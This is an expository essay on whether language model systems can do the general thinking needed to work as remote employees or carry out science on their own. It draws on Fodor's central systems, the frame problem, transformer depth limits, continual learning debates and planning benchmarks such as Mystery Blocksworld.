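# Can Language Model Systems Think Well Enough to Work as Remote Employees or Automate Science?

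## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of writing to produce text, one small piece at a time. Systems built on such models answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The release made a question older than language models more pressing: can a machine do the general thinking that people use to plan, remember, judge and discover? The practical questions are whether such a system could do the job of an employee who works entirely by computer, and whether it could do scientific research without people.

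The question is about what philosophers and psychologists call central cognition. This is general-purpose thinking that draws on anything a person knows to form beliefs, plan and decide, as distinct from perception and movement.

### Fodor's central systems

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor drew this line in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. On one side he put input systems, the specialized mechanisms that turn light and sound into a usable picture of the surroundings, and speech into sentences. They are fast, automatic and, most importantly, "encapsulated", meaning that each works from its own restricted store of information and cannot use the rest of what the person knows. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing opposite ways, and one still looks longer after the viewer has measured both with a ruler. Fodor (1985),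 in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared perception to the blink reflex. A person blinks when an old friend jabs a finger toward the eye, even if the person is certain that the friend means no harm. Choosing a chess move is a different sort of process, because it depends on whether the player wants to win, what the player knows about the game, and what the player guesses the opponent believes.

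Playing chess is a task for what Fodor called central systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* lists their work as forming beliefs, planning and making decisions. Fodor held that central thought is "isotropic", meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) quotes his illustration that "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only someone can think of the connection. He held that central thought is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how much support a belief has depends on properties of the whole belief system. These include how simple the system would be with the new belief added and how many old beliefs would have to be dropped.

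Fodor took both properties from the way scientists confirm theories, and he regarded scientific discovery as ordinary higher thought "writ large". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a link between solar physics and evolutionary theory, which the nineteenth-century dispute over the age of the Sun illustrates. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, since no source of heat known to him would last longer. Charles Darwin thought evolution needed far more time than that. A calculation about heat was therefore relevant to the origin of species, which is an example of isotropy. The conflict could have meant that natural selection was wrong, that geologists had misjudged the age of rocks, or that physicists did not yet know every source of heat. The last turned out to be true, as physicists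 found when they worked out nuclear fusion. In *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (2018), the philosopher Georges Rey writes that scientists are normally in this position when a prediction fails. He says the fault may lie in the hypothesis, the apparatus or almost any background belief, and that no one has an adequate theory of how scientists choose among them.

Critics of Fodor dispute his account of how the mind works. Peter Carruthers and many evolutionary psychologists hold that specialized modules carry out central thinking too, and Jesse Prinz doubts that even perception is encapsulated. These objections leave the description of the task mostly intact, because it is hard to deny that people's beliefs draw widely on what they know. Fodor himself doubted that computation could produce this kind of thought.

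### The faculties that tests can reach

No one can test directly whether any of a system's beliefs may bear on any other. Researchers test narrower abilities instead, and two recent schemes set out which ones. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind for artificial general intelligence, list ten faculties drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also arrive at ten, which they take from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistics on test scores. Both lists include perception. The parts that belong to central cognition come down to these:

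| Faculty | What it covers | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Drawing conclusions that follow from premises; finding the rule behind a set of examples | Work out an unstated sorting rule from right-or-wrong feedback |
| Planning | Devising a sequence of actions that reaches a goal | Order the moves that bring a puzzle to a stated end position |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and updating it | Apply a series of operations to a short list of digits and give the final list |
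| Storing knowledge | Keeping new facts, events and procedures after the moment has passed | Follow a correction from an earlier session without a reminder |
| Retrieving knowledge | Reaching stored knowledge quickly and accurately | Answer factual questions without inventing anything |

The schemes classify planning differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a kind of reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues put it among the "executive functions", along with suppressing impulses and switching between ways of thinking. This difference matters little. The distinction between storing and retrieving information matters more, since a system may recall a vast number of facts from its training but keep nothing from yesterday's conversation.

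Cognitive tests like these can help explain why a system failed at a job, but finding out whether it can do the job requires trying it on the job itself. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will fail at some things that most people can do. That is plausible, but machines may be able to compensate for a weakness in ways that people can't. For example, a system with poor memory and an excellent search engine might do well enough in a job where a forgetful person would not. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities one by one partly so that such compensation cannot hide a gap, and they state that their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues also want trials of complete workflows alongside the cognitive tests.

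### Copying the mind and matching its results

Whether language model systems can work as remote employees or automate science depends on what the systems achieve, not on whether they think by the same mechanism as a person. A client who receives a correct set of accounts has what the client paid for, whether or not the process behind it resembled an accountant's. Burnell and colleagues design their tests on this principle, citing the vision scientist David Marr. Rey describes artificial intelligence as a field that has largely worked this way, aiming to solve problems that usually take intelligence, whether or not the machine solves them as people do. Fodor's own philosophy is partly compatible with this idea, since he was an early defender of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, so that brains and quite different physical systems might share one. The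 practical questions require even less, because an employer does not have to decide whether the machine has mental states.

The employer also doesn't have to settle what "reasoning" means. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some philosophers hold that a thinker makes an inference only by taking the premises to justify the conclusion. By that definition, a language model cannot reason if it has no beliefs, no matter how many theorems it proves. Other accounts require only general procedures that work regardless of the subject matter, and some require even less.

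How a system produces its answers still matters. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability the task is supposed to reveal. A model may answer a test correctly because the questions were in its training data, or because some superficial pattern happens to go with the right answers, and then fail when someone rewords the question. An awkward test can also conceal an ability. An employer cannot try out every case in advance, so knowing how the system produced its past answers would help predict how it will handle new cases.

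### From predicting text to acting

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the numbers go through a stack of layers. At every layer a mechanism called attention adds to each token's numbers some information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones so far, which Millière and Buckner write as

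$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}).$$

A forward pass is one run of this computation, from the input text to the probabilities. For the input "To be or not to", the model may give most of the probability to "be". Software then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model gets its abilities from two stages of training. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make it better at predicting the next token in text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Posttraining on sample conversations and people's rankings of answers makes it usable as an assistant. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after that, so a model in use relies on what it learned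 in training and on the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can consider at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that these windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even a very large window empties when a new session starts, so continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training, needs another mechanism.

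A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work the model can do before it must produce a token. Aschenbrenner compares a model that answers at once to a person who has to solve a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes while working toward an answer, eases this limit because each later pass can use what earlier passes wrote. By 2022 researchers had found that prompting a model to "think step by step" improved its answers. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison described o1 as a specialized extension of that trick.

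OpenAI then trained the chain of thought itself by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. In the simplest form of this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is known, a program checks the answers, and the reasoning that led to correct ones is made more likely. This suits verifiable tasks, those whose results someone can check quickly and reliably, such as formal proofs or code with tests. OpenAI did not publish the details, as *o1 a technical primer* notes, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one was failing. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question, so developers could now improve answers by using more computing power when the model was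 in use as well as during training.

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a contest for strong high school mathematicians, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Human raters much preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from a training method that works best where answers can be checked. OpenAI also warned that beating people with doctorates on a science test did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects. Models trained this way are now called reasoning models, and o1 itself is being retired.

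A reasoning model on its own still only produces text. Surrounding software, called a scaffold, turns it into an agent. Suppose the task is to fix a faulty program. The scaffold gives the model the instructions and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command to open a file, and the scaffold executes it, adds the file's contents to the context and runs the model again. The model then proposes a change, the scaffold runs the program's tests and adds any error messages to the context, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the model marks the work as finished or the loop reaches a limit. A scaffold may also save notes for later sessions, or have one copy of a model criticize another's plan.

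The software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 by itself solved about 2% of the problems in a benchmark of real software repairs, and 14% to 23% inside an agent called Devin. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. They concede that, oddly, the same model then counts as more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became smarter when given a calculator. This doesn't matter to someone thinking of hiring the system, since people also use calculators at work.

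### The two standards

To meet the remote worker standard, a system must do a computer-based job from start to finish, at a quality an employer or client would accept. The best-known description of such a system is the "drop-in remote worker" in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. This agent joins a company and goes through onboarding like a new hire. It messages colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat service, and uses the company's software. Given a big project, it works independently for the equivalent of weeks and returns the finished work. Aschenbrenner has a stake in the subject. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence after OpenAI fired him in April 2024. That is a reason to treat his forecasts with care, but his description is useful even to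 someone who doesn't expect such a worker soon.

Remote work is a useful test because it requires much more than cleverness. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes after arrival, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. Such a person becomes valuable after a month, mostly by remembering what they learn. Aschenbrenner puts a person's inner monologue at around 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. A context window of a million tokens would hold about a month of that, with no room for the documents, and people stay in jobs for years.

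The standard for science is carrying research through without people. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a question that is open, worth answering and within reach.
2. Find out what others already know about it.
3. Form a hypothesis, along with the rival explanations that would have to be ruled out.
4. Design an experiment, calculation or proof strategy that could tell them apart.
5. Carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong.
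6. Interpret the result, including what a failed prediction counts against.
7. Revise the hypothesis or the method, often several times.
8. Write up the result and defend it against people who doubt it.

Some of these steps can be verifiable tasks, especially in mathematics and computing, where a machine can check a proof or run a program. Choosing the question, designing an informative experiment and reading its result correctly can seldom be checked quickly. These steps require research judgment, and they are where Fodor's two properties cause the most difficulty. Kelvin's error was in his assumptions, since his calculation followed from them.

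The two standards overlap, since many scientists work at a computer for an employer. Aschenbrenner's test for artificial general intelligence, a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, falls under both. But a system could meet one standard without meeting the other. A system that keeps a small company's books might remember which supplier always bills late, ask the manager about an odd invoice and close the accounts every month for five years. It would meet the remote worker standard for that job even if it could never come up with an original research question. Another system might choose its own problems in number theory, prove new theorems and answer referees' objections, with each project small enough to fit in a single context window. In its field, it would be doing science without people, but no firm would keep it as an account manager if it forgot what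 a client had told it three months earlier.

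## Arguments from how language models are built

When an agent forgets what a client told it three months ago, the failure is predictable from its design, because nothing in the design preserves past conversations. Critics of language models have looked for other failures that follow from the design. If some part of central cognition is impossible for a system built this way, better training won't get it to the remote worker standard or to independent science.

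The most common argument is that language models only predict the next token, so they cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out later training, which rewards models for things other than prediction. It also assumes that the goal that shaped a system fully describes what the system does. The same reasoning would imply that people can't do algebra, because evolution selected their brains for leaving descendants. Better arguments identify a specific design feature and a specific kind of thinking that it seems to prevent.

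### Finding what is relevant

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a problem while describing actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. If a program's only rules are that painting sets an object's color and moving sets its position, it can't conclude that the object in the garden is blue, because those rules don't exclude the possibility that the move changed the color. The programmer has to add that moving doesn't change color and painting doesn't change position, and with M actions and N properties there may be almost M × N such rules. Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem with default rules, by which things stay as they were unless there is evidence of a change.

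Philosophers saw a larger problem behind it. Imagine a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The room temperature hasn't changed, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with as many beliefs as a person can't re-examine all of them every time it moves an arm. It could re-examine only the relevant ones, but it would have to know which those are, and that depends on what it is doing. If it is making tea, it needs to notice that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to notice the patch of shelf where the cup stood. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

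In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor turned the worry into an argument that computation cannot explain central cognition at all:

1. A computer responds only to the form of its symbols, and a symbol has the same form wherever it appears.
2. How much a belief matters depends on the other beliefs and plans around it. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow ruins a plan to sail to Chicago and makes no difference to a plan to drive there.
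3. Central cognition depends on such differences all the time.
4. Therefore computation cannot carry out central cognition.

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reply that something can make the same contribution everywhere and still have different results. Adding a gram of mass does almost nothing to the Moon but could make an unstable star collapse, because the effect depends on what is already there. Likewise, "no wind tomorrow" could keep the same form and still combine differently with a sailing plan than with a driving plan, so the conclusion doesn't follow. They separate this from what they call the relevance problem, which is about speed. A machine that had to go through everything it knows before each decision would seem hopelessly slow, and people manage without doing so. They regard this as an empirical puzzle that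 hasn't been proved insoluble.

Attention bears on both problems. For each token $i$, an attention mechanism computes a weight for every token $j$ up to that point:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers computed from token $i$, and $k_j$ is a similar list computed from token $j$. The better the two lists match, the larger the weight, and the more information token $i$ takes from token $j$. So although the words "no wind tomorrow" enter the model as the same numbers in every text, a few layers later their numbers depend on whether the text is about sailing. Every operation is local, yet the result depends on the whole context, much as Ludwig and Schneider said it could. A standard model goes through everything in the context. With a million tokens, each attention mechanism makes a million comparisons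 for each new token. The hardware does them in parallel, which makes this strategy fast enough to be practical, though it looked absurd for the robot.

This deals with the difficulty for facts in the context window. Facts that the model learned in training are also available without a search, because the weights that store them take part in the computation. The difficulty returns with facts that are in neither place, such as an old email on a company's server, because the agent has to suspect that something useful is there and think of what to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about search engines, which can instantly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" but can't work out that bananas and mandolins matter to the problem at hand.

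*Naturalizing relevance realization*, which argues that cognition is not computation, adds that rules of thumb can make a messy problem manageable only after someone has picked out the features they apply to, which was the original problem. This is a good objection to programs that need a programmer to list the relevant features in advance, but it has less force against a network that learns from examples what to attend to. Still, the text a language model receives usually reflects a person's judgment about what was worth writing down. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave 13 language models a written version of the frame problem. A good answer would show that a model can discuss relevance sensibly, but the task's author has already chosen which details to include.

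In a harder test, a company's files would contain a fact that shares no keywords with an agent's assignment and matters to it only through several steps of inference. The test would measure whether the agent finds the fact without a hint, and whether it still does so as the files grow from hundreds to millions. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that covers part of this by testing whether a system brings up new facts that are only implicitly relevant.

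### The number of steps in a forward pass

Suppose five pointers lead from A to D, D to C, C to E, E to B, and B back to A. Following four of them from A leads through D, C and E to B. The third move seems impossible to make before the second, because the second determines where the third starts.

Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, can learn to do this internally. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs where one variable may get its value from another, which gets its value from a third, and so on. The network learned to pass information along the chain whatever the variables were called. But a model that makes one move per layer will run out of layers if the chain is long enough. This is the intuition behind the serial depth argument, according to which a language model cannot solve some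 problems because they need more consecutive steps than the fixed number of layers in a forward pass allows.

Computer scientists have made this precise with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits whose gates can take majority votes, whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, and, most importantly, whose depth stays the same however long the input becomes. *Let Me Think!* (2025) states that for any transformer with a fixed number of layers and any polynomial $p(n)$, some function in TC⁰ matches the transformer's output on inputs of length $n$ to within $2^{-p(n)}$, which makes the two practically identical. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ leaves out many ordinary problems, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. If so, a fixed-depth transformer would fail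 at those problems on long enough inputs, however it was trained. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that making the model wider hardly helps, because with depth fixed, the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

All of this concerns a model that must answer at once, and writing out intermediate steps changes the result. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much power each amount of writing adds. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their main result, a polynomial number of written steps captures exactly the class P, which contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The main results fit together as follows, for an input of length $n$:

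| Layers | Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | None | At most TC⁰ |
| Fixed number | About log *n* | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Fixed number | Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P |
| Fixed number | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |
| About log *n* | None | Some problems believed to lie outside TC⁰, including finding a route through a network of one-way links |

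The proofs mostly work by having the transformer simulate a simpler machine. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the written tokens record the machine's state and memory contents, and the transformer carries out the machine's computation one step at a time. In the pointer example, the model writes "D", reads it back, looks up where D leads, writes "C", and continues for as long as necessary, so no single pass has to do more than one lookup.

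The last row of the table shows that, for some problems, the limit may only matter for very long inputs. A model can work out in one round where two moves lead from every starting point: A to C, D to E, C to B, E to A and B to D. Combining those results gives four moves from every point, and the next round gives eight. At that rate, a chain of a million pointers takes about 20 rounds, and GPT-3 already had 96 layers. So the theorem, which is about inputs of unlimited length, doesn't show that a large model must fail at any pointer chain that would fit in its context. But a model may not learn this shortcut in training, and many problems have no known shortcut. An example is working out the output of a large logic circuit, where each gate may depend on any of the earlier ones.

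Experiments fit the theory fairly well. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps improved results on inherently serial problems but not on problems in TC⁰. It also cites a 2021 result in which a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer without intermediate steps. The argument holds for a single forward pass but fails for a reasoning model, which makes as many passes as it needs.

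The theorems show that suitable weights exist, however, not that training will find them. They also assume that the model carries out each step correctly. In 2024 the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken suggested that many failures at long tasks come simply from unreliable steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 15 steps with probability $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%. For 100 steps the probability is about 0.6%. A model that writes at length therefore needs some way to notice its mistakes.

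### Generating thoughts and assessing them

In his 2025 essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Rafael Harth argues that language models can generate thoughts but have no specialized function for assessing them. In humans, he says, thought generation is unconscious and produces the ideas that come to mind. Thought assessment is conscious and deliberate, as when someone mulls over an idea and gradually realizes that it is worse than it seemed. Hard research, he argues, requires long chains of steps in which each depends on the last, and nobody can guess the end of such a chain in one go. He concludes that improving generation alone brings diminishing returns, and that models have much further to go than their test scores suggest.

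Harth tested the models on a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. The task is to choose numbers so that four adjacent cards each have two neighbors that match each other, while the other three cards each have neighbors that differ. Most people first think of making many cards identical, see that this gives too many matching neighbors, try alternating two numbers, and then change one card to get something like 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning and was occasionally right. By 2025, o3 and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were checking their conclusions and starting again when a check failed. One DeepSeek model produced the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong answer, while R1, the company's reasoning model, solved the puzzle.

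Harth's own history of the puzzle suggests the best reply, and he concedes part of it. A generator can read what it has written and write an assessment of it, so a system without a separate assessor can in principle do any amount of sequential reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers also strengthens whatever checking helped to produce them. An employer wouldn't care whether generating and assessing happen in different parts of the network. It's also uncertain whether the human mind divides this way. Harth admits that his account of the two functions is vague and that he would need more than 20,000 words to defend it.

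The remaining argument is about training. Harth separates reasoning whose result is easy to verify, like the card puzzle, from reasoning whose result is hard to verify. He counts inventing new concepts among the hardest cases of the latter. His example is GPT-4o's two-sentence proof about abelian groups. The proof is short because it uses Pontryagin duality, a concept mathematicians had already developed, and Harth estimates that they had done 99% of the work. It is unclear whether training on verifiable tasks teaches a general habit of criticism that carries over to choosing a research direction.

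Reading a model's chain of thought won't settle whether it assesses its own reasoning, since a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" may not have assessed anything. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right, and that training on nonsensical reasoning sometimes gives better results. A more informative test would be to give models research plans in a field without an answer key, some of them seriously flawed, and compare their judgments with those of experts who later saw how the plans turned out. The missing assessor would no longer matter if the models did as well as the experts. If models that are excellent at checking proofs did badly, Harth would be right about research even if he were wrong about the mind.

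### Learning after training

Harth also suspects that a system can't absorb new concepts unless its weights change. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has developed this into a separate argument. In people, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes more gradually, whereas a model in use has fixed weights. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues roughly as follows:

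1. Some fields consist of concepts built on other concepts, so that nobody can understand the later ones without first understanding the earlier ones.
2. People learn such a field because their brains change along the way. After a few weeks, a sentence that was gibberish makes sense.
3. A model with fixed weights comes to its context afresh on every forward pass, and has only a fixed number of layers in which to understand it.
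4. Some fields need more serial steps of understanding than those layers allow.
5. Therefore no textbook, and no set of notes, will enable a fixed model to master such a field.

Byrnes offers a thought experiment. Developers train a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. A person would need weeks or months to learn the subject but would eventually answer them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because it can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices, and it has to rebuild its understanding of all of them on each pass. He thinks it would fail even with the private notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent the subject.

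The serial depth results suggest a reply, which one reader made. A model can work out what a matrix is over thousands of tokens, then write an explanation in terms it already understands. Later passes can take in that explanation quickly, and the numbers the model stores for those words then serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing notes that help it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a similar scheme, which would score a model on later tasks it does with its own notes, including some where the notes don't help, and penalize notes that are too long. Byrnes answers that an explanation in the context is only one more page of textbook. He accepts that a model could imitate any computer by writing out its steps, but says someone can follow a program's steps without understanding the program.

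Byrnes is right that the theorems don't settle the question, because they don't show that a model could learn a field this way with a practical amount of resources. But his fourth premise is a conjecture. Nobody knows how much new understanding a model can get from a really good explanation in one pass through dozens of layers, and Byrnes acknowledged that no one had run the linear algebra experiment. Running it with a large model would be expensive. A cheaper version could use a smaller model, or an unfamiliar branch of mathematics that its inventors didn't publish until after the model was trained. Success on questions well beyond the supplied texts would refute him, while repeated failure would support him, especially if models did well after training on the same material.

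Developers could also let the weights change. Byrnes sets this option aside because the learning would then come from the program that collects experience and retrains the model, but an employer has no reason to do the same. New training can damage old abilities, though, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Learning, Fast and Slow* proposes a compromise in which a model picks up the details of a task quickly through its context while its weights change slowly. In February 2026 the company Sakana presented another approach, in which a second network reads a document and directly produces a small set of changes to the model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but it might be enough for a model to remember a client's invoice preferences.

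AI companies' spending is indirect evidence that the problem of continual learning was unsolved at the end of 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were soon going to learn such things on the job. A company might still do it to have something to sell in the meantime. Some work may also need little continual learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers whether long contexts, good retrieval and better models could suffice, just as airplanes can fly without flapping their wings. It is easy to imagine these being enough to keep a small company's books, but the case Byrnes has in mind is closer to founding a new branch of mathematics.

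Suppose that Byrnes is right and language models need replacing. Many people infer that general AI must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander rejects that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in 2026. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $a$ years has an even chance of lasting another $a$. In its usual form, the probability of waiting more than $t$ further years is

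$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a + t}.$$

The transformer was nine years old, so the median estimate for an equally important invention is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within a third of that time, or three years. If the field needs something as fundamental as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. He adds that adoption would be quick, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were mostly spent scaling up, and the computing power now exists. If progress from scaling stopped, companies would turn to the alternative designs that researchers had already proposed.

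This is a weak forecast, because the answer depends heavily on which invention one counts from, and the next design may not suit the hardware built for the current one. But Alexander doesn't need a precise forecast to make his point. Even a sound proof that language models can't learn like people wouldn't tell us whether a system that can is three or thirty years away.

### An argument that turned on test results

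The inference that Alexander attacks had looked more reasonable two years earlier. In June 2024, the pseudonymous AI safety writer Egg Syntax published *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a response to Aschenbrenner's prediction of drop-in AI researchers. It defined general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in unfamiliar situations. Egg Syntax argued that if language models cannot do this, and neither greater scale nor scaffolding makes up for it, then general AI requires at least one more major breakthrough, and extrapolating from Aschenbrenner's graphs is a mistake. If they can reason this way, his prediction becomes much more plausible.

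Egg Syntax did not claim that the design ruled out general reasoning, and cited Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem as showing that transformers are capable of it when they can write out steps. The open question was whether training had produced this ability, and Egg Syntax found three kinds of failure especially troubling. Models did badly at rearranging stacks of blocks (particularly when researchers disguised the wording), at scheduling trips and meetings, and at ARC, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to resist memorization. Chollet held that models only seemed to reason because they had seen so many similar problems.

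Some of this evidence was poor. A reader found a scheduling problem that asked for a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik. Those add up to 16 days unless a day of travel counts for two cities. The disguised block problems had one object "feasting" another, which is so unlike ordinary English that a failure might be weak evidence about planning.

Then o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved about half of the disguised block problems, which earlier models had almost never managed. In November 2024, Egg Syntax's *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* raised the estimated chance that the existing approach, with tools and scaffolding, would reach original AI research from 65% to 80%. The new model also more than doubled GPT-4o's score on ARC, though Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done equally well without o1's kind of training. o1-preview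 used far more computing power per question than its predecessors. Egg Syntax thought this mattered little because the question was whether language models could reason generally at all, and because companies would gladly pay for better answers to research problems.

The change of mind was justified, but it was narrower than the second post's title suggests. Replying to readers, Egg Syntax claimed only that o1-preview had overturned the best evidence against general reasoning, not that it reasoned reliably about arbitrarily hard problems. One reader objected that people still supplied the models with the language, the tools and the problem. A block puzzle, even a disguised one, states every relevant fact, so solving it does not resolve Fodor's difficulty about relevance. Egg Syntax then planned an experiment to test whether models could do scientific research in small invented worlds, where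 they could not rely on remembered answers.

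## Laboratory tests of reasoning and planning

Egg Syntax wanted invented worlds because models train on so much of the web that their training data often includes published test questions or close copies of them. Researchers call this test contamination, so a high score on an old public test proves little by itself.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by disguising a familiar puzzle so that remembering the usual wording doesn't help. They can also make the puzzle bigger than any published version, or build a kind of puzzle that nobody has seen before. But a disguise can be so confusing that it hides a real ability, and a bigger puzzle gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A company that knows what kind of puzzle is coming can also make thousands of similar puzzles and train its model on them.

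### One problem in two wordings

Blocksworld is an old planning exercise in AI research. Blocks stand in piles on a table, and a hand has to rearrange them. The hand can hold one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top of it. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2022, includes such problems for language models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example in which a blue block sits on an orange block, with a red and a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. The hand has to move the blue block off the orange one first, so the shortest plan has four steps.

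Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its terms renamed to disguise it. Blocks are called "objects", and "on top of" becomes "craves".

| | Plain wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange | b craves c |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put blue down on the table | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |
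| Goal | Orange is on blue | c craves b |

A solver can find the disguised plan by working backward from the rules alone, without knowing that "pain" means the hand is holding the block. Only "overcome" makes one object crave another, and overcoming c from b requires "pain c". Attacking c produces "pain c" but requires "province c" and "harmony", and "province c" is missing at the start. Feasting b from c supplies "province c" but removes "harmony". Succumbing b restores "harmony", and the solver can then attack c and overcome it from b.

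Valmeekam and colleagues gave models 600 problems in plain wording and 600 in disguised wording, each with three to five blocks. Before o1, the best score on the plain problems was 62.6%, by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and no model reached 5% on the disguised ones. The strange vocabulary doesn't fully explain the difference. Even with a key that translated every disguised term back into blocks, GPT-4 solved only about 10% of the disguised problems, compared with roughly 35% of the plain ones. A system that could both translate and plan should have been able to combine the two skills. These results were good evidence that the earlier models relied heavily on familiar text.

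o1-preview scored higher, solving 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The researchers worried that the "feast" and "harmony" disguise might have leaked into the training data, so they made a new one from random strings of letters and digits. On this version, o1-preview scored 37.3% and earlier models scored zero. o1-preview's lower score could reflect contamination, but random strings are also harder to tell apart. The model also did worse on larger problems, solving only 23.6% of 110 plain problems that had six to 20 blocks and took at least 20 steps.

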